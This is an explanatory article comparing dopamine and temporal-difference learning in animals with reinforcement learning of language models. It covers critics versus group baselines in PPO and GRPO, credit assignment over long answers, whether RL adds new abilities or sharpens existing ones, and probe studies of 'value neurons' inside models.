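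Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of changing how much each prompt counts, depending on how varied its rewards are. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages in the two-out-of-eight example are +0.75 and −0.25.

### Why the baseline does not decide what the policy learns

The critic's prediction and the group mean both serve as baselines, and a baseline leaves the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update unchanged. To derive this, take a state s in which the policy chooses each action a with probability π(a|s), and subtract the same number b from the reward whichever action it takes. The average contribution of b to the update, ignoring its minus sign, is:

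Σ π(a|s) × b × ∇ log π(a|s) = b × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step replaces ∇ log π with ∇π/π, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls the log-derivative trick. The second step adds up the probabilities, which always sum to 1, so the gradient of the sum is zero.

For example, suppose a model with a softmax policy, like the one for the two buttons, chooses between two answers and picks the correct one with probability 0.25. The gradient for the correct answer's score is 0.75 when the model picks that answer and −0.25 when it picks the wrong one. The table below shows each gradient multiplied by the reward minus a baseline, for three baselines.

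| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 10 | −6.75 | 2.5 | 0.1875 | 16.0 |

An accurate baseline of 0.25 cuts the variance by more than half. A baseline of 10 is far too high, and it makes the correct answer *less* likely each time the model samples it. But the model samples the wrong answer three times as often, and those updates make the correct answer more likely by just enough to leave the average update unchanged. With a very inaccurate baseline, a policy-gradient learner's updates therefore still point in the right direction on average, although it may need an impractical number of samples to make progress.

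The same mistake would stop a value learner from reaching the right prediction. Suppose it learns to predict the reward for these answers with the update V ← V + α(R − V). The prediction V settles at 0.25, where the average error is zero. If the program subtracted a fixed 0 instead of V, the prediction would keep rising by an average of 0.25α per answer, and if it subtracted 10, the prediction would keep falling. In TD learning, the subtracted prediction is the quantity being learned, so subtracting the wrong number changes what is learned and not only how fast.

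This contrast has limits because a TD error also includes the next state's value. A baseline must not depend on the action just taken, but this value does, since the critic calculates it after the new token. When λ is below 1, the critic's mistakes can therefore change the average direction of the policy update. Yuan and colleagues write that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the V(sₜ) that the formula subtracts, leaving the later predictions in place. Qi and colleagues say explicitly that errors in those predictions bias the advantage.

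The proof also covers only the basic update. PPO limits changes differently depending on whether the advantage is positive or negative, and a baseline can change that sign. In GRPO, the group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, which is harmless because it shrinks the update without changing its direction. In a group of eight, it multiplies the difference between that answer's reward and the average reward of the other seven by 7/8.

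A critic used as a baseline can receive information that the policy lacks, as long as that information does not depend on the chosen token. Qi and colleagues gave their critic the reference answer to each mathematics problem, which helped it predict whether the policy would succeed. In a small test, training rewards rose faster, but performance on new problems also peaked and began to decline earlier.

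Developers normally discard the critic after training, so nothing calculates a reward prediction error while the model answers people. An animal's dopamine neurons, in contrast, keep responding to rewards and cues long after the animal has learned a task. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an exception, in which researchers froze a trained critic and used its predictions as the only reward for further training. The policy at first did better than one trained by PPO on the real reward, but then lost the gain.

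### How critics failed on long answers

PPO had worked well for ordinary RLHF, but it failed when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The models' answers became shorter as soon as training started, and their test scores fell. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to false prediction errors.

Developers often started the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts a low reward early in the answer and a higher one later, whatever the policy writes. If the prediction climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, the TD errors along the answer add up to +0.4 even if the policy did nothing good. Tokens near the start accumulate the most false credit, which led the policy towards shorter answers. These errors resemble those in the TD account of dopamine ramps,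 but they came from a badly initialised critic.

If λ had been 1, the critic's low early predictions would have been only a poor baseline. But λ was usually set to 0.95, which shrinks the final error that would have cancelled the false credit. For a token with 100 more to follow, that error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and with 1,000 to follow, the weight is practically zero. The critic's training had the same problem, so whether the answer was right had little effect on its early predictions.

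Yuan and colleagues made two changes in their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They trained the critic in advance on answers from a fixed policy, and they set λ to 1 for the critic while keeping it at 0.95 for the policy. The score on American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

*VAPO* (2025) made further changes to PPO and tested the method with each change removed in turn. The complete method scored 60 on a mathematics test, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. It scored 11 without advance training of the critic, 33 without separate λ settings, and between 45 and 55 when any one of the other changes was removed. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the critic's accuracy, although removing changes one at a time doesn't show how much each would contribute by itself.

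VAPO also adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(α × length)

The developer chooses the constant α in this formula. Wei and colleagues calculate that, in a long answer, the final outcome has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the advantage of the first token. VAPO set α to 0.05, which gives a weight of about two billionths, so the signal for early tokens consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's predictions. A later method discussed below uses the same formula with α at 1.5, which gives the outcome a weight of about one half. Both methods are versions of PPO with a critic, but the signal for early tokens in VAPO is much closer to the dopamine error of TD theory.

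A bootstrapping critic can also seem more accurate than it is. Qi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the critic's training targets its predictions explained. When the targets included the critic's own earlier predictions, this share quickly approached 100%, but the policy's training remained unstable. The critic had learned to make predictions consistent with its own earlier ones. Training it on final rewards made learning more stable, as did restricting its predictions to the range from 0 to 1. The only possible rewards were 0 and 1, but the unrestricted critic had predicted values above 1 and below 0.

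### Are critics coming back?

According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, succeeded with GRPO. The usual reasons were that critics take up memory, complicate training and give unreliable value estimates. *Unlocking the Critic* likewise describes a baseline computed from several answers as the standard method for reasoning models, and cites systems from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax trained without a value network.

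DeepSeek has stayed with GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each first on examples and then with GRPO. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the experts' token probabilities on text that this model had produced. This last stage, called on-policy distillation, needs neither a reward nor a prediction of one, because the experts' probabilities are the target. The final model learns what the experts learned from reward without going through the same updates.

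Z.ai, another Chinese developer, trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the company switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, a model for long-running tasks such as software development. The attempts were so long that the team divided them into pieces, which made it hard to average over whole attempts, as GRPO does.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SAO, the method behind the switch. They point out another problem with groups, which is that some attempts take far longer than others and GRPO can't use any of them until the slowest has finished. By then the policy may have changed, in which case it learns from answers that an older version wrote. SAO takes one attempt per prompt and uses it immediately. With no group to supply a baseline, it relies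 on a critic, which it updates twice for every policy update.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter model, where it scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME, against 84.2% for standard GRPO. Much of this gap comes from SAO's stricter limits on policy changes rather than its critic, since GRPO scored 93.5% with the same limits. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the stricter limits scored 27.0%. SAO did clearly worse when they replaced its critic with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards.

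*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and SiliconANGLE both report that Z.ai kept SAO for GLM-5.3. At least one developer is therefore using critics again in its leading models, but most developers have not been shown to do the same.

Other recent work also favours critics, at least under some conditions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a critic needed fewer samples on mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues used one answer per prompt and matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, when the total number of answers was equal. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers trained a critic in advance to reduce noise in the policy updates. However, a critic can still be badly calibrated early in training, and *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on SAO, focuses on the errors that result.

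Wei and colleagues offer the best explanation so far for these mixed results. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, which is the number of answers in each update. A larger batch averages out noise but does not reduce bias. A critic should therefore help most when batches are small and noise is the main problem, and GRPO should catch up with PPO as batches grow.

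The results mostly followed this pattern. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at batches of about 1,000 answers. It matched the least bootstrapped version at 256 but did not overtake it. On longer tasks, where the model operated a computer through typed commands, GRPO needed batches of about 2,000 to match PPO. The evidence for these tasks is weaker because each setting had only one training run. The critics in these experiments also had information hidden from the policy, which may have made them better than ordinary critics.

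This would help to explain why SAO benefits from its critic, since Hou and colleagues used batches of 128. It also suggests that the choice between PPO and GRPO depends largely on how much computing each needs. Wei and colleagues estimate that critics are most worthwhile when little computing is available, and that GRPO reaches similar performance with less computing once batches are large enough. TD learning requires a prediction however much computing is available.

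### Critics that learn a distribution

A few researchers have built critics that predict a range of returns, which brings language-model training closer to the distributional account of dopamine. The critic in *DVPO* (2025) has several output layers on top of a shared network. Each layer predicts a set of quantiles of the return, and the method averages their predictions. This design is meant to keep the critic stable when rewards are noisy or partly wrong.

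*DFPO* (2026) also extends the TD error to whole distributions:

δ = R + γZ(next) − Z(current)

Z is the distribution of possible returns, represented by a sorted list of quantiles. The formula subtracts each quantile from the one in the same position for the next state, so an optimistic prediction is compared with the next state's corresponding optimistic prediction. In the distributional TD learning that Dabney and colleagues applied to mice, each prediction is instead compared with samples from all the next state's predictions, so the two methods use different algorithms to apply the same idea.

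*Start Classifying* (2026) trains a critic to sort returns into categories instead of predicting a number directly. This can make values easier to learn, but the critic doesn't necessarily represent the odds of different returns.

Distributional critics add little when the reward is pass or fail. If the only possible returns are 1 and 0, an average of 0.3 means a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0, so predicting the average already specifies the whole distribution. Two prompts with the same average can't have different spreads, although the fixed and variable odours in the mouse experiments did. A distributional critic might still learn better internal representations, or cope better with faulty checks. It has more to represent when a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale.

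These are research methods, and the recipes that DeepSeek and Z.ai describe don't rely on them. DeepSeek's GRPO has no critic, and SAO's critic predicts a single value.

### What laboratories do not disclose

Most of this evidence comes from academic experiments and from developers that release their models' weights, but even those developers don't publish every detail of their training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't fully tell which behaviour earned reward.

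OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish complete training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't establish whether those models learned with a critic, a group average or some other baseline, or how much their policy updates bootstrapped. Outsiders can only guess whether any of these models was trained on a TD error like the one attributed to dopamine.

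## How does credit reach the right step in a brain and in a language model?

After a reward, a learner has to work out which of its connections and earlier steps contributed to it. Language models are better at assigning credit to connections, because backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each one, while a burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once. TD learning may give brains an advantage in assigning credit to steps, because it passes credit back from moment to moment, while most language-model training gives every token of an answer the same score. But mice have more specific teaching signals than a single broadcast, and researchers have found ways to score the intermediate steps of an answer, so both differences are smaller than they first appear.

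### A separate correction for every connection

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so its output is w₂w₁x. If x is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. A small increase in w₂ raises the output by twice that amount, and a small increase in w₁ raises it by three times that amount. Backpropagation computes these multipliers, called derivatives, for every weight in one pass, moving back layer by layer from the output.

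The derivative for w₁ is w₂x, so the correction to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A brain that used backpropagation would have to send errors backwards through connections that matched the forward ones. *Local processors*, a review of computation in the branches of neurons, gives this need for matching connections as one reason many researchers consider backpropagation biologically implausible.

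A language model trained on reward also receives little feedback, often a single reward for a whole answer. But backpropagation computes exactly how a small change in each weight would change that answer's log-probability. The update is still noisy, because another answer to the same prompt might have earned a different reward.

### Why a broadcast signal gets noisier in a larger network

A network can learn without backpropagation if its neurons vary their activity at random. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks* describes one such method, node perturbation, a three-factor rule in which each synapse keeps a trace of its input multiplied by the receiving neuron's random variation.

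The trouble is that each neuron gets credit for what all the others did. Suppose N neurons each vary by a tiny amount, ξ, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in some small unit. Neuron i's variation changes the reward by gᵢξᵢ. To estimate its own effect, the neuron multiplies the total change in reward by its own variation:

ξᵢ × (g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_Nξ_N) = gᵢ + noise from the other N − 1 neurons

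If every g is 1 in a network of N neurons, the signal is 1 and the noise typically has a size of √(N − 1). The noise is therefore 10 times as large as the signal with 101 neurons and 100 times as large with 10,001. Averaging over trials divides the noise by the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 100 trials in the first network and 10,000 in the second.

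Varying the weights is worse than varying the neurons, because there are more weights. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) calculates that the added variance grows in proportion to the number of units when the units vary, and to the square of that number when the weights vary. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) finds that the overlap between a random change to W weights and the best direction of change is typically proportional to 1/√W, the same square root as in the example above.

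Such methods can still learn. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites an earlier test on handwritten digits with a network of about 79,000 weights. After 50,000 updates on 1,000 images each, the network recognised 92.3% of the digits when trained by weight perturbation and 97.7% when trained by gradient descent. Supplying more signals can narrow the gap. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), the best results on a larger network came from giving small parts of it their own objectives, about 250,000 in all.

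### A dopamine signal for one pathway

Dopamine may act less like a single signal broadcast across the brain than the standard account assumes. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed mice from their first day on a task until they had mastered it. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. Of 40 mice, 30 reached at least 70% accuracy.

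Many of the mice learned to use only one of the two patterns. A mouse might respond to the pattern on the right when it appeared and otherwise choose left, which works because each trial has only one pattern. Such a mouse can be equally accurate on both sides, so an ordinary reward prediction error should be the same for both patterns. But dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, rose only for the pattern the mouse used. Water after the unused pattern still produced a large response, as if the mouse had not expected it.

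Liebana and colleagues explained this with a network that has two layers of adjustable weights. One pathway carries the visual patterns, and another carries everything that stays the same between trials. Each pathway's second layer learns from its own prediction error, while the first layer learns from the total error:

stimulus error = reward − prediction from the patterns

constant error = reward − prediction from everything else

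total error = reward − both predictions together

If the reward is 1, the stimulus patterns predict 0.6 and the constant inputs predict 0.3, there are three possible errors. Subtracting only the patterns' prediction from the reward gives 0.4, subtracting only the constant inputs' prediction gives 0.7, and subtracting both gives 0.1. Recorded dopamine best matched the first of these, the stimulus error. A network with only one layer of adjustable weights did not develop the one-sided strategies.

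A two-layer network that used only the total error reproduced the animals' learning just as well, so the evidence for separate errors comes from stimulation. In five mice that relied on the pattern on one side, the experimenters stimulated dopamine fibres in this region for about half a second after wrong choices. The mice then did worse when they saw that pattern, but not when they saw the other one. Giving water after wrong choices affected both kinds of trial, especially those with the pattern on the unused side. Only the model with separate errors reproduced this difference between stimulation and water. However, the stimulated bursts lasted longer than natural ones, and Coddington and colleagues found that mice can learn different things from oversized stimulation than from reward-sized stimulation.

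These results suggest that the brain solves part of the credit problem through its wiring. If a region receives only certain inputs, and dopamine there signals an error based on those inputs, errors from other pathways add less noise. Dopamine could still reach many synapses at once within the region. The model also needs a suitable error in its first layer, which stands for the cortex. Recordings from the striatum can't show how the cortex would get one.

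Separate evidence points to finer signals in the cortex. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, neuroscientists had doubted that living circuits could send tailored signals to individual neurons. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each. Because the experimenters decided how each group affected the reward, they knew which direction of change in each neuron's activity would help. Signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, had opposite signs in the two groups and predicted how each neuron's activity would change. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the team reports that disturbing these signals with light disrupted learning. This is strong evidence that the brain does not learn only from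 a broadcast signal, but it does not show that the cortex calculates the tailored signals by backpropagation.

### One score for thousands of tokens

Backpropagation does not solve the separate problem of assigning credit over time. It computes how each weight affected the probability of each token, but not which tokens made the answer right. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem in a hard mathematics competition. Agents in one setup for fixing software averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one bad command in its third turn, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty.

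A shared score works because its mistakes tend to cancel, though only over many answers. A token that doesn't affect the outcome is as likely to appear in good answers as in bad ones, so training raises and lowers its probability by equal amounts on average. Useful tokens appear more often in good answers, so their probability rises overall.

A critic could give credit sooner, as TD learning does, if its predictions were accurate enough. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether the critic in ordinary PPO could identify which of five possible next steps in a mathematical argument was most likely to lead to a correct answer. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance, even though it had looked well trained by a standard measure of fit.

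VinePPO relies on a training program's ability to return to any point in a text. It feeds the unfinished answer back to the model, has the model complete it nine times, and uses the share of correct completions as the value of that point. If 3 of 9 completions starting before a step are correct, and 7 of 9 starting after it are correct, every token in the step gets an advantage of 7/9 − 3/9, or about 0.44. This calculation has the form of a TD error, but its values come from finished answers instead of a learned prediction. An animal can't estimate values this way because it can't return repeatedly to the same moment.

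The extra completions made each update slower, but VinePPO needed fewer updates. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed about 36% of the updates and two-thirds of the time. The method is harder to apply to agents because, as Zhang points out, feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the websites or files that the agent has changed since.

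Process rewards score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program could check every step. Adding rewards for correct steps raised first-try accuracy by 4 to 5% on problems longer than those used in training.

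Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one competition problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. When a second language model also gave partial credit for five key steps, the success rate rose to 92.2%. A good step-level reward can therefore help a lot when someone already knows the solution, but the gain on new problems could be far smaller.

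VinePPO helps by dividing up the information in the final reward more precisely among the steps, which resembles what TD learning does with a reward. Unlike TD learning, process rewards help by adding information that the final reward didn't contain, because they mark which steps are correct.

### How much experience each learner gets

The mice in the wheel task took a median of 3,376 trials over 19 days to reach 70% accuracy. Mice can learn simpler tasks much faster. When Burke and colleagues spaced rewards ten minutes apart, mice learned what a tone meant after about nine pairings.

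Language models go through experience much faster than animals do. In one set of experiments described below, each update used 8 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 answers. At that rate, a mouse's 3,376 trials would be enough for a little over three updates. The tasks are too different for this to show which learner is more efficient, but it suggests why they might use different methods. A developer can average out the noise in a shared score over thousands of answers, while an animal gets one trial at a time, equivalent to a batch of one. Wei and colleagues found that critics help language models most when batches are small.

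The models also start reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge. Even the small models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained from scratch were first pretrained on 10 billion tokens. A model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof by chance, so if only correct proofs were rewarded, it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Mice, too, begin an experiment with working senses and movements they inherited, and with weeks of experience.

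Finally, animals keep learning while they act, with no separate training phase. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before release. The model can still use whatever is in its current context, including corrections from the user, but its weights stay the same until the developer trains it again.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Because pretraining supplies so much, it isn't obvious what reinforcement learning adds. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

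Suppose a model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0. The average success rate on a single try rises from 21% to 45%. But with 128 tries at each problem, the original model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves B. Researchers call this sharpening because training has concentrated the model on answers it could already produce.

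Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement-trained models did better than their base models on one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test, and for 24 of them they found at least one answer with valid reasoning.

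The likeliest cause is that a model can't earn reward for an answer it never writes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, because every answer in the group fails. Clay and colleagues showed the effect by rewarding models only for producing an exact film quotation:

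| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When they gave partial credit for text that came close to the quotation, the second model's rate rose to nearly 50%. They conclude that all-or-nothing rewards cause the limit, not reinforcement learning itself. Animal trainers get around the same limit by shaping, which means rewarding rough approximations first or starting with an easier version of the task. Liebana and colleagues deliberately did not use shaping, and a quarter of their mice never learned.

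Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer the most convincing explanation of why studies disagree, because they controlled everything their models had read. The models saw problems of 2 to 10 steps in pretraining, and on problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved success on the first try but not within 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised success within 128 tries by as much as 42% and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps. Reinforcement learning also helped the models apply their skills to problems set in an unfamiliar context if about 1% of the pretraining data had come from that context, but failed to do so if the share was 0.1% or less. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that models learned to chain more steps together only if their earlier training had included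 some two-step chains.

Other replies are less decisive. Cai and colleagues raised success within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. But their method first showed the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better in two tries than its base model in sixteen, but in Yue's experiments the base models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up.

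The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a partly pretrained model improved results at both 1 and 32 tries. When the model had first been trained on supervised examples, the same training only sharpened it, improving results at 1 try but not at 32. A small test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found sharpening, with a gain of 2.1 points at 1 try and a fall from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 tries.

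The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. On familiar problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It can also build new or longer combinations of skills when the model sometimes succeeds or gets partial credit along the way.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, thinks that language models learn from the wrong source. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the models learn to imitate what people would say, while animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. He also said that predicting the next token is not a goal in the world, and that a model that cannot learn from its own experience while in use lacks the central part of intelligence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay he wrote that year with the computer scientist David Silver,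 called for agents that learn continually from the results of their actions.

Patel replied that imitation and learning from experience can work together, since a model trained on human writing has a much better starting point for learning from reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objected that animals do not start from scratch either. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has shaped its brain to do so, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

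Reward training addresses part of Sutton's criticism. When a program runs a model's code and scores the result, the model learns from the results of its own actions. The experiments on sharpening also support Patel, because the models learned little from reward on tasks where they had no chance of success after pretraining. Neither reply addresses Sutton's point about learning during use. A model with fixed weights can adapt to what is in its context, but it does not build lasting skills from its work as an animal does.

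## Do language models contain value neurons or dopamine neurons?

Developers usually discard the critic after training, but a language model might still contain its own estimate of how well an answer is going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found activity in several open models that predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and a weaker signal that tracks changes in that chance as the model writes its answer. They called the sources of these signals value neurons and dopamine neurons. "Value" fairly describes what the first group predicts, but "dopamine" suggests more than the evidence supports, because dopamine changes what an animal learns and the study doesn't show that the model learns anything from its signal.

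### Predicting success before the answer begins

At each layer, a language model encodes the text so far in a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Xu and colleagues call each number a neuron, though "coordinate" is more precise. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the hidden state whether the finished answer would be right. The probe learned by reducing TD errors across the answer, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. The model's weights stayed fixed.

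They then removed the coordinates to which the probe gave the smallest weights. The probe's predictions hardly got worse even when only about 1% of the coordinates remained. These remaining coordinates are the value neurons. The same thing happened in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and the tests covered mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions.

The predictions were only modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that the probe rates a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, and using the length of the question alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, length predicted success better than the value neurons on both tests. In a separate mathematics test, the probe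 mostly scored above 0.8 by the end of the answer.

The result for question length shows how a probe can predict reward without finding anything like an inner judgement. If harder problems tend to be longer, a coordinate that tracks length will help predict reward.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look for value inside a policy. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning that favours some randomness, the best policy satisfies

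log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here Q is the value of an action, V is the value of the state and τ sets how random the policy is. The policy depends on Q and V only through their difference. If two possible tokens have values of 0.8 and 0.7, the model should choose between them as it would if their values were 0.3 and 0.2. A model could therefore choose well without representing its chance of success. Xu and colleagues present this argument as motivation, not proof.

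Reward training doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. About 44% of the coordinates in the top 1% of the original model's probe were also in the top 1% for each trained model, compared with about 1% for random sets. The value neurons probably come from pretraining. Human writing is full of mistakes and corrections, so recognizing that an argument has gone wrong helps a model predict the next word.

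### Switching off the value neurons

To test whether the model uses these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model they tested scored 75.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. As controls, they zeroed random coordinates, and coordinates that a similar probe had picked out for predicting the next token.

| Layer | Value neurons off | Random coordinates off | Next-token coordinates off |
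|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

Such a large effect from so few coordinates makes it unlikely that the probe picked them arbitrarily. But a model could fail at mathematics because it had lost something that any long calculation needs. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how switching off the value neurons in layer 2 affected reasoning and factual recall.

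| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The comparison rules out general damage to everything the model does. It is weaker evidence that the coordinates are related to reward, since a factual question also has a right answer, which the model has some chance of giving. Answers to factual questions are also usually much shorter. Suppose the damage adds a 0.3% chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. A 5-token answer would avoid such an error 98.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would avoid one only about 41% of the time. A better control would be a long task that needs accuracy but little reasoning, such as copying out a table.

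Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might not select the same coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. They partly checked the effect of activation size by switching off "rogue dimensions", coordinates known for extreme values. In layer 2 that lowered the MATH500 score only to 65.8%, so these outliers can't account for most of the drop. However, setting a coordinate to zero can do more than remove information. If a coordinate normally stays near 20, later layers have never received a zero there. Replacing each coordinate with its average value would be a gentler test.

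They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that helped them better understand these results. They had not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Following progress through an answer

To find dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs. At each break they estimated the chance of success by completing the answer repeatedly, much as VinePPO does, and treated the change in this estimate from one break to the next as a TD error. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's average activity during the paragraph, and again found that a small set of coordinates predicted them about as well as the full set.

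One coordinate shown in the paper's illustrations, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step in a problem it seemed likely to fail, and dips when it makes a mistake in a problem it seemed likely to solve. Switching off the top 20% of value neurons moved the peaks and dips, while switching off a random 20% changed little. These are selected examples, and the overall match was weak. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers, though the best layers presumably did better.

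That figure also covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Xu and colleagues left out smaller changes to concentrate on meaningful ones, but this makes it hard to tell an error signal from a value signal. A rise of more than 0.3 must end above 0.3, and a fall that large must end below 0.7, so a coordinate that tracked only how good the position is now would tend to be higher after rises than after falls. The two signals differ most clearly when things go as expected, because an error signal then returns to zero, but the paragraphs that would show this are missing. With a cutoff of 0.1, which includes more of them, the correlation fell to 0.15.

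The signal is still useful for guiding search. The model wrote four versions of each next paragraph, and a program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The gain over the best alternative was large for one model and tiny for the other two. The probe thus picks up something about the quality of a step, which may or may not be a prediction error.

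### TD errors in a model that learns from its prompt

A model with fixed weights can still get better at a task using information in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a small text-based game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. The record of earlier rounds stayed in the prompt. After seven rounds of random choices, the model made its own choices for the rest of the 30-round game, and it found the best strategy in many of the 100 games. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

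Demircan and colleagues fitted several learning rules to the model's choices. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to learn the value of each action, fitted better than a rule that used only the immediate reward. A rule that repeated earlier choices fitted worse than chance, which is evidence against the possibility that the model was just copying the pattern in its prompt, as a language model might well have done.

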